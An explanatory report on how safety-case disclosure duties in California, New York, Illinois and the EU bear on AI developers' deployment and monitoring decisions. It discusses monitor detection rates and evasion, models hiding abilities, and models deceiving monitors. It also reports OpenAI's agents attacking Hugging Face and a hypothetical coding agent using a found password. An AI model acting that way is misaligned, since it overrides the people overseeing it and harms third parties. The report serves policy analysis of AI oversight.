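# Disclosure obligations for AI developers' safety cases and their effect on deployment decisions

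## What is a safety case, and what does it mean to disclose one?

A safety case is a document in which the developer or operator of a system argues, step by step and from evidence, that the risk of using it in a particular setting is acceptably low. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have begun to write safety cases before they train or deploy a model. A disclosure duty requires a developer to show its safety evidence to someone outside the team that produced it, such as a regulator, an outside expert, the company's board or the public. These duties come from laws and from companies' voluntary commitments.

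Much of the evidence concerns safeguards, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit harm from a model. One example is a monitoring tool, which inspects a model's inputs, outputs, actions or reasoning and flags suspect behaviour. A developer that expects outsiders to read how well its monitoring works might build a better monitor. It might also choose not to have one, because the problems a monitor finds could be embarrassing to disclose.

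The practice of writing safety cases began in Britain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal start to 1965, in the nuclear industry. Offshore oil, aviation and other industries also adopted it after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older approach of only requiring companies to follow fixed design rules.

### The parts of a safety case

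Two 2024 papers applied the method to frontier AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if its developer deploys it in a specific setting. The estimated probability of catastrophe during a fixed period, the deployment window, must stay below a threshold such as 0.1 percent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a far stricter example, in which a system fails if its yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. Both numbers are illustrative, and they measure slightly different things. Still, it matters a lot who sets the threshold. Buhl and colleagues expect regulators to set it in most regulated settings. Where the developer sets it, they want reviewers to examine the choice.

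The threshold is part of the top claim, which the rest of the document supports. Sub-claims, if all of them are true, together imply the top claim. Evidence consists of observable facts such as test results, expert judgements and records. The developer uses arguments to explain why this evidence gives enough reason to believe the claims. The developer also states what Buhl and colleagues call the scope: which model the case covers, with what access, for which users, with which safeguards running, and until when. A change that falls outside the scope calls for a new case.

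The burden of proof separates all this from a folder of test reports. Buhl and colleagues start from the assumption that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. A developer cannot meet that burden by proving that it ran every recommended test; it has to explain why the results mean that the risk is acceptable. (A risk report, a looser kind of document, gathers the evidence for and against risk and need not conclude that the system is safe.)

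Clymer and colleagues sort the available arguments into four families, which they illustrate with reasons to believe that a robber won't steal a diamond: the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or is honest (trustworthiness), or the head of the security firm vouches that the diamond is safe (deference). For AI, an inability argument claims that a model could not cause the harm in question even with every restriction removed. A control argument claims that it could not do so given the restrictions in place, including monitoring. A trustworthiness argument grants that the model could cause the harm but claims that it reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument relies on the judgment of credible AI advisers that the system is safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability and then, as models grow stronger, on control. Disclosing a safety case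 would then reveal how the developer's safeguards work, rather than mostly what the model cannot do.

### An example: the coding agent

Suppose a developer has built a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision, and wants its engineers to use it on the company's own code. (The figures are invented.) The safety case's top claim is that six months of this use carry an acceptably low risk of serious harm. Serious harm here means that the agent sabotages critical code or copies confidential data out of the company. The case covers use only by employees, with no access to the open internet and with the monitoring tool running at all times. If anyone retrains the model, a new case is required.

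The first sub-claim is that the agent has limited abilities. To support it, a red team (staff who play the attacker) lists the ways the agent could do serious harm and designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous acts. If the agent fails 38 of 40 tasks, that result means little unless the argument also shows that the tasks are good stand-ins, that the testers have drawn out everything the model can do, and that the agent won't pick up the missing skills during the six months. Drawing out everything the model can do is hard because a model may do badly without the right prompt, or may even hide its ability. Clymer and colleagues recommend checking for this by training the model on human demonstrations of the task.

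The second sub-claim is that the monitoring tool catches harmful actions in time. The red team stages 200 attacks and the tool flags 180, a detection rate of 90 percent. How much protection this provides depends on how staff respond. If they shut the agent down at the first flag, an agent that keeps attempting sabotage has a 10 percent chance of getting anything past the tool. If they dismiss the flags and let the agent keep running, at least one miss becomes more likely than not after seven attempts (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52, if the misses are independent). The safety case therefore also needs to include response times and false alarms. With 50,000 sessions a month and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, staff would have 500 false alarms to clear each month, which would take 250 hours at half an hour each.

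The half-hour resembles a real limit at OpenAI, which expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company estimated that its monitoring system needs extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models use as they run.

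A third sub-claim is that nothing in the agent's use so far contradicts the other two. The evidence is the incident log, which records every confirmed case of the agent doing something it should not have. Suppose the log has three entries, and in one, the agent used a password it found in a file. If the monitoring tool missed that incident, the true detection rate may be lower than 90 percent. If no test had predicted it, the claim of limited ability looks weaker. OpenAI described a similar case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company observed failures that its earlier evaluations had not captured. It paused access, wrote new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

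| Evidence | Claim it supports | Why a developer might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Results on proxy tasks | The agent has limited abilities | Published tasks can end up in training data and stop working as tests; the two passes show which dangerous skills are within reach |
| Detection rate and list of missed attacks | The tool catches harmful actions | The list is a guide to evading the tool |
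| False alarms and response times | Staff can act on the alerts | They expose costs, staffing and the hours when nobody is watching |
| Incident log | Use so far fits the other claims | Security holes, confidential code, employees' names, material for lawsuits and bad press |

Some of these reasons concern security and others concern reputation. A list of missed attacks would help an attacker, while the 90 percent figure alone would help very little but might embarrass the company. If the company redacts both, the public cannot tell whether it withheld each one for security or to protect its reputation.

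Other information is never written into the safety case. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, an opinion piece about European enforcement, that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. In the example, somebody chose the six-month window and judged 200 staged attacks to be enough. Even the unredacted version might give the number 200 and omit that a colleague had asked for 2,000.

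Real safety cases for AI are less tidy than this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, a stage of training, and left out deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) noted. Feakins and colleagues make the more basic criticism that most work on frontier AI concentrates on deployment, whereas safety engineers build a case from the first design until the system retires. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of the decisions its engineers made throughout its development, not because the test planes stayed in the air. A case that a developer assembles at the end risks becoming "paper safety", a bureaucratic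 exercise that confirms what the company had already decided. This criticism applies more to Clymer and colleagues than to Buhl and colleagues, who describe the safety case as a living document that starts during development. If developers followed that advice, they would also have more to disclose, and sooner.

### Internal and external deployment

The coding agent is an example of internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. External deployment makes a model available to customers or the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates both from a research stage, in which the company trains and tests models in closed environments, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

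Internal deployment is in some ways no safer than external deployment. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that draws on the same OpenAI document, reports that employees can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. The risk rises with that access. External deployment carries a different risk, because many strangers will try to trick the model into misbehaving. If the developer in the example decided to sell its agent, it could not reuse the old safety case, because a detection rate from 200 attacks staged inside one company's code would be weak evidence about what customers might attempt.

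Outsiders also learn less about internal deployment than about external deployment. OpenAI's public *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which borrows its definitions from Californian and EU law, covers externally deployed models but internal ones only "in some cases". California's law requires developers to publish a report on a model before they deploy it but to send their summaries of risk from internal use to a state emergency office, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists controls on internal deployment, safety evidence before release and independent verification as three separate gaps in the UK's framework.

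### Who sees which version

Disclosure starts inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a deployment needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. For training runs, OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 would have several senior managers review the safety case, each with a veto, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026). A busy manager may well read only a summary of the safety case, which would make the veto less effective.

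A regulator can receive the unredacted version if the law entitles it to one. Buhl and colleagues add that the regulator needs somewhere secure to keep the document and staff able to judge it. They urge developers to share safety cases with governments above all, and to consider sharing "potentially redacted" versions with research organisations, companies that build on the model, and the public.

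External reviewers are people or organisations outside the developer who examine its evidence and give an opinion. They may have more access to the system than a regulator does, but on terms that the developer negotiates. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, who describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the arrangement but thought it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Depending on the evaluation, reviewers can see source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can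 judge.

Clymer and colleagues propose a more combative role for outside experts, as in a trial. They want a third party to write a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, for the regulator to read alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected the method, and that its inventors meant it to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Whether a risk case accompanies a safety case or replaces it, whoever writes it needs to see the evidence first.

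For the coding agent, the board might get two pages with the detection rate and the three incidents. The regulator might get the full text and the log. The external reviewer might get the monitoring tool itself and permission to try its own attacks on it. The public might get one sentence saying that a monitoring tool reviews the agent's actions and that the developer considers the risk low.

### Whether to deploy, and with which safeguards

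A disclosure duty could change whether or when a developer deploys a model, and which safeguards the developer deploys with it.

The two decisions are linked. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to such harm. Under a rule of this kind, whether a model can be deployed may depend on how well a monitoring tool works. Suppose the developer of the coding agent learns that a regulator will see its monitoring tool's 90 percent detection rate and may find it low. The developer could postpone deployment, add a second monitoring tool, or remove the agent's access to the most critical code. It could also drop the monitoring tool and base the whole safety case on the claim that the agent has limited ability, which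 would leave no detection rate to disclose.

In 2026, OpenAI held back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, and extended monitoring to all internal deployments in which models use tools. Neither change is evidence about the effect of disclosure, because OpenAI had a stronger reason to make them. In July, its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Clearer evidence would have to track releases and safeguards separately, because a count of postponed releases would miss cases where a developer quietly switched off a monitoring tool.

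## What must developers disclose today, and to whom?

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of frontier AI to disclose safety evidence. None requires a full safety case. The state laws require a description of the company's methods, a short report on each new model and notice of serious incidents. The closest thing to a safety case is a report that companies send to EU officials if they have signed a voluntary code. Under that code, the officials receive an unredacted version. Under an Illinois law, a private auditor will receive an unredacted version from 2028, but the state will not.

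In December 2026 the Californian and European duties are in force. Those in New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027 or later.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA's archive copy of the statute, 2025). Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties.

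The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Most of the harms covered in the coding agent's safety case, such as sabotaged code and leaked company data, would fall well short of this threshold.

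A large developer must publish a framework on its website describing how it approaches ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The company decides what to write about each topic. A promise to review its monitoring tools annually would cover the topic just as well as a promise of a 95 percent detection rate. But the company must comply with whatever it publishes, so the more specific promise is riskier. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

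Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Most of the required contents are basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all this in a system card, the document on tests and capabilities that many companies already publish with a model.

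Only external deployment triggers the transparency report, so a company could use the coding agent on its own code for years without publishing one. It would instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company picks. The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. A company that made no such assessment would have no summary to send, but it would probably be breaching its own framework, which must describe how it assesses this risk.

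#### Redaction and omission

A developer may redact what it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This preserves the evidence for a lawsuit, but the Act does not entitle the emergency office or anyone else to read it in the meantime.

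The rule also has a large gap, because it covers redactions but not omissions. Suppose the company sells its coding agent and publishes a transparency report. It has to explain itself if it blacks out the list of attacks that the monitoring tool missed, but not if it leaves the 90 percent detection rate out of a summary. The main limit on such omissions is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company might well argue that a short summary without the number met both conditions.

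#### Incidents

Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the emergency office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this causes death or injury;
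- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Nobody was hurt when the coding agent used a password it had found in a file, so the incident would be reportable only if the agent had also deceived the company and made a catastrophe materially more likely. It almost certainly would not qualify. Even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may not have qualified, because a loss of control without injuries does not count by itself. The public will learn about the reports only in aggregate, through a yearly account that the emergency office must produce from January 2027, with names and trade secrets left out.

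Deception of a monitor is also the one event on the list that a company may never discover unless it has good monitoring.

#### Penalties

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of any such company's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

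No official approves a framework or a transparency report, so a company with an inadequate one can still release its model and risk the fine. The same fine applies to a company that breaks its own framework, for example by deploying a model without the safeguards it promised.

Unredacted evidence is most likely to reach the state through employees. Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may take information to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. The company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to stop them from doing so.

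### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert.

Much of the wording comes from California. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, calls the frameworks and transparency reports in the two states identical. That is nearly right. The amended bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, where California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. An official who thought a framework too vague would have slightly firmer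 ground in New York. (Another law-firm summary, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, gives New York a threshold of 100 casualties and a minimum training cost of $100 million. The amended bill has California's threshold of 50 and no cost test.)

The grounds for redaction and the duty to keep the unredacted information for five years are the same as in California. Developers send the new office summaries of risk from internal use every three months. A developer may request a different schedule, but here the office has to agree to it. The office may share the summaries with other parts of government.

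Incident reports in New York are due much sooner, within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger matters for anything a monitoring tool flags. If engineers spent ten days working out whether a model had deceived them, a Californian developer might argue that it discovered the incident only on the tenth day, but in New York the deadline could already have passed.

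The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Again, no official reviews safety evidence before a release. The Act does prohibit large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licensing requirement, but the statement's listed contents are the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people, none of which concerns the model's safety. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

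The New York office's power to make rules could matter more in the long run. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, and the New York State Senate's text gives information after a critical incident as one example. California's emergency office has no comparable power to widen what developers disclose. It is unclear whether New York's office could use its power to demand unredacted test results, and nobody can test this until the law takes effect.

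### Illinois and the compulsory audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The state House had passed it 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Levi and colleagues note that it is the third state law of this kind and the first to require an independent audit. They also note that the Trump administration strongly opposes any state regulation of AI developers.

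The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028. The Act sets no later date for reporting incidents or publishing transparency reports, so those duties seem to begin when it takes effect. They largely repeat the other two states' rules, and the deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, as in New York. The one small addition is that summaries of risk assessments must be machine-readable.

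Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit is annual, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. It may set strict conditions on that access, such as requiring the auditor to read the material on its premises, restricting note-taking and forbidding copies.

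This is the only right that American state law gives an outsider to read the unredacted version. Its value depends on what the auditor must assess. The Act requires an opinion on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties and a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, but not a judgment on whether the model is safe enough. If the framework for the coding agent promised that a monitoring tool would run during all internal use, the auditor could check the logs to see whether it did. The auditor would have no duty to decide whether catching 90 percent of staged attacks was good enough, which a safety case has to establish.

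The auditor could, however, check redactions, because the section of the Act that contains the duties under audit also requires that a redaction be necessary to protect trade secrets, security or safety. An auditor who had read the redacted and unredacted versions could report that the company had hidden a number merely because it was embarrassing. This would not solve the problem of omissions. If a company publishes a two-page summary with nothing blacked out, the unredacted version is the same two pages, and the auditor would have to argue that the underlying test results were reasonably necessary too.

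Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If these officials ask for access to the report, they still get a redacted version. The drafters evidently expected that officials might hold an unredacted report, because the Act's public records exemptions cover any in their possession, but the officials have no right to demand one. From 2028, the private auditor that the developer pays will therefore be able to read more than the state can.

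Violations, including skipping the audit, carry fines of up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for later ones. A poor audit result does not automatically affect deployment. As in New York, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts to operate in the state.

Levi and colleagues, who write for companies that have to comply, suggest a trial audit before the first compulsory one. The trial could let a developer find and fix a weak safeguard before any outsider had a right to see it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois agency must designate any federal rules that are at least equivalent on incident reports, risk and independent audits, and that developers could then comply with those rules instead of the state's.

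### California's two laws on auditors

California has so far set rules for AI auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, on how independent organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 became law on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as the country's first framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks.

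An earlier version of SB 813 shows what such assessments might cover. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the June 2026 version, which would have created a commission to write two sets of standards. Under the minimum standard, an auditor would check whether a system complied with state law. Under the advanced standard, the auditor would also judge whether the system's risk was appropriate given its purpose, its likely misuses and the people it affected, and whether the developer's measures against that risk were adequate. The advanced audit would have been close to a review of a safety case. Technology trade associations opposed the bill, and it changed before it passed.

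AB 1405 also depends on other laws to require audits. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025), the 2025 version set minimum standards for audits carried out under any state statute. But SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it uses outside assessors. A developer that never hires an auditor has no audit for AB 1405's standards to cover and no outside assessment to describe under SB 53.

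### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model secure. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

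The Act gives little detail about documents. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides that detail. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that has not signed must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

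Signatories write a framework, much as in California, and a Model Report for each model. In the report, the developer must justify in detail why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, including the safety margins it has allowed, and give the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also document the evaluations and mitigations, including their limits, and attach any reports from external evaluators. A developer that wrote a safety case for the coding agent could reuse most of it here. The Code still does not require a safety case, because it prescribes contents rather than a structured argument from evidence to a top claim, and it leaves the developer to define acceptable risk.

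The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The report is due by the time the developer places the model on the European market. A developer acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer if it first supplies an interim report. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Developers may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards from the summary. EU officials must keep what they read confidential.

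Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. In Europe, a signatory would have to report a theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt, while California would not require a report in that case.

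The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also ask for documents, evaluate a model itself, and request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer that ignores such a request. Developers don't need approval before release, but of the authorities described here, only the Commission can respond to a bad report by trying to take the model off the market.

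| Rule | Main documents | Who receives them | What the developer may redact | When they are due | Maximum penalty | Can an inadequate document stop a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework; transparency report; summary of risk from internal use; incident report | The public gets the first two; the Office of Emergency Services gets the others | In published documents: trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, matters covered by other laws | Transparency report by deployment; internal summary every three months; incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
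| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No; operating without the ownership statement is unlawful |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | As in New York, plus an annual audit report | The public and the state get redacted audit reports; the auditor reads the unredacted versions | As in California | Audit report published within 30 days of receipt; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No; operating without the ownership statement is unlawful |
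| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | None that a frontier developer must publish | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | None for declining an audit | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Framework; Model Report; incident report; public summary where necessary | The AI Office gets the full text; the public may get a summary | For the AI Office, only what national security law requires; for the public, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Model Report by market release, or up to 15 business days later; incidents within 2 to 15 days | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not in advance; the Commission can seek restriction or withdrawal |

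### What companies have promised

Some voluntary commitments go beyond the state laws. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months. In certain circumstances, the policy also requires Anthropic to appoint external reviewers, who see the report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. Anthropic's models did not yet require such a review when the policy came out, but the company said it was already running pilots.

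In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the law should require something similar of every developer of advanced systems. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the proposal. At least one independent evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report and system cards, have access to the developer's most capable models and be able to question its staff. The evaluator would then publish a review covering the rigour of the analysis, any disagreement with the key claims, and whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate and material. It could publish its concerns freely as long as it didn't disclose confidential information. Unlike the auditor in Illinois, this evaluator would have to give its own view of the level of risk.

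Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in an essay from the same month, which the committee also quotes. He wanted mandatory third-party testing of the most powerful models, with the power to block or reverse the release of any that failed. None of the state laws grants that power.

Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope and results of its testing with each frontier model, along with its reasoning for the decision to deploy. For a model above the "High" threshold, it also describes its safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this where necessary, "such as to protect intellectual property or safety". Those reasons are only examples, whereas SB 53 has a closed list. The framework also lets OpenAI decide whether a deployment warrants outside testing, and separate contracts determine what access the four reviewers it signed up in November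 have.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case when a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels. A corporate governance body has to find the safety case adequate before general release. This is a stronger check on deployment than any of the laws provides, but the company carries it out alone. The framework does not commit the company to publishing the safety case or showing it to an outsider. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share information with the appropriate government authorities.

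These promises are no longer entirely voluntary. A large developer that uses its policy as its framework under SB 53 can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking it. But the company can weaken the policy first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A promise to show reviewers an unredacted report therefore binds the company only until it publicly changes the policy.

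On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so if a company shut out its auditor, the auditor could not rely on the accord in court.

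Federal reviews of models before release also began by agreement. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The institute could test the models and suggest safety improvements, but the agreements gave it no power to delay a release. A tester with access to a model can learn things that its developer left out of the documents or never knew. But access to the model alone does not give the tester the developer's incident log, or the detection rate of a monitoring tool that runs only inside the company.

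## How does a duty to disclose enter the decision to deploy a safeguard?

The three American state laws require a developer to run a monitoring tool only if its own framework promises one, and the fines are small compared with a large developer's revenue. If a disclosure duty changes which safeguards developers deploy, it will probably do so by changing the benefits and drawbacks of deploying them.

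A simple rule captures the trade-off. (The rule and its numbers are an invented illustration, not a result from the literature.) Without a disclosure duty, a developer deploys a monitoring tool if

pL > C

where p is the chance that the tool averts a serious loss in a given year, L is the part of that loss that the developer would bear, and C is the tool's cost in computing power, delay, staff and false alarms. Suppose the tool has a 2 percent chance of averting an incident that would cost the developer $100 million. Then pL is $2 million. If the tool costs $3 million, the developer does without it.

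That may be a bad decision for everyone else. If the same incident would cost outsiders another $900 million, the tool would avert $20 million of expected harm for $3 million. Customers partly correct this problem. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build on an AI model, bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, and so will pay more for a safer one. This gives the model's provider a reason to invest in safety, but people who buy nothing from the provider have no such influence.

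With a disclosure duty, the developer deploys the tool if

pL + V > C + K + S + rI

V is the gain from readers seeing that the tool exists, compared with how they would treat a developer without one. K is the cost of extra documentation. S is the effectiveness the tool loses when outsiders learn about it. The last term multiplies r, the chance that the tool finds something reportable that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, by I, the cost of reporting it.

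| Who reads the evidence | Values (in millions of dollars a year) | pL + V | C + K + S + rI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside | pL = 2, C = 3 | 2 | 3 | No tool |
| The public, attentively | V = 4, K = 0.5, S = 0.5, rI = 1.5 | 6 | 5.5 | Tool deployed |
| The public, inattentively | As above, but V = 1 | 3 | 5.5 | No tool |
| A confidential reviewer, unredacted | V = 3, K = 0.7, S = 0.1, rI = 0.5 | 5 | 4.3 | Tool deployed |

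With inattentive readers, the tool falls short by 2.5 instead of 1. This developer wasn't going to deploy it anyway, but a second developer, for which pL is 4, would have deployed it without any duty, because 4 is more than 3. Under a duty to inform an inattentive public, the second developer would not deploy it, because 5 is less than 5.5.

Comparing the two rules shows that the duty makes the tool more attractive whenever V is greater than K + S + rI, whatever the tool itself costs. Whether this changes the decision depends on how close the decision would have been without the duty.

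Researchers have modelled parts of this problem for AI, but apparently not all of it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* covers audits and fines, which raise spending on safety but reduce the profits from adopting AI. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) studies minimum levels of safety investment. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation of AI companies, evaluators and regulators. It lists transparency mandates among the policies the simulation could test, but does not test them.

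### What makes each term larger or smaller

S depends on how much detail the developer discloses and to whom. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure. At one level, researchers share prompts and test records with vetted readers but not with the public. The paper compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they synthesise the drug. For the coding agent, the detection rate would correspond to the trial results, and the list of missed attacks would be closer to the synthesis method. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, weighing the benefits and risks of disclosure separately for capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

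Attackers can learn from silence too. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an AI system knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it publicly. When the defender is strong, the AI proves it and the attacker stays away. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. On average, the defender does worse than it would without the AI. By analogy, developers that advertise their good monitoring tools may point attackers towards developers that say nothing. Confidential review avoids this if nothing leaks.

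rI depends partly on the law. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought it "far from clear" whether the three state laws required a report even of the attack on Hugging Face. If they did not, r is low for most of what a monitoring tool would find. A low r favours deploying the tool, but it also means that the duty leads to the disclosure of fewer of its findings.

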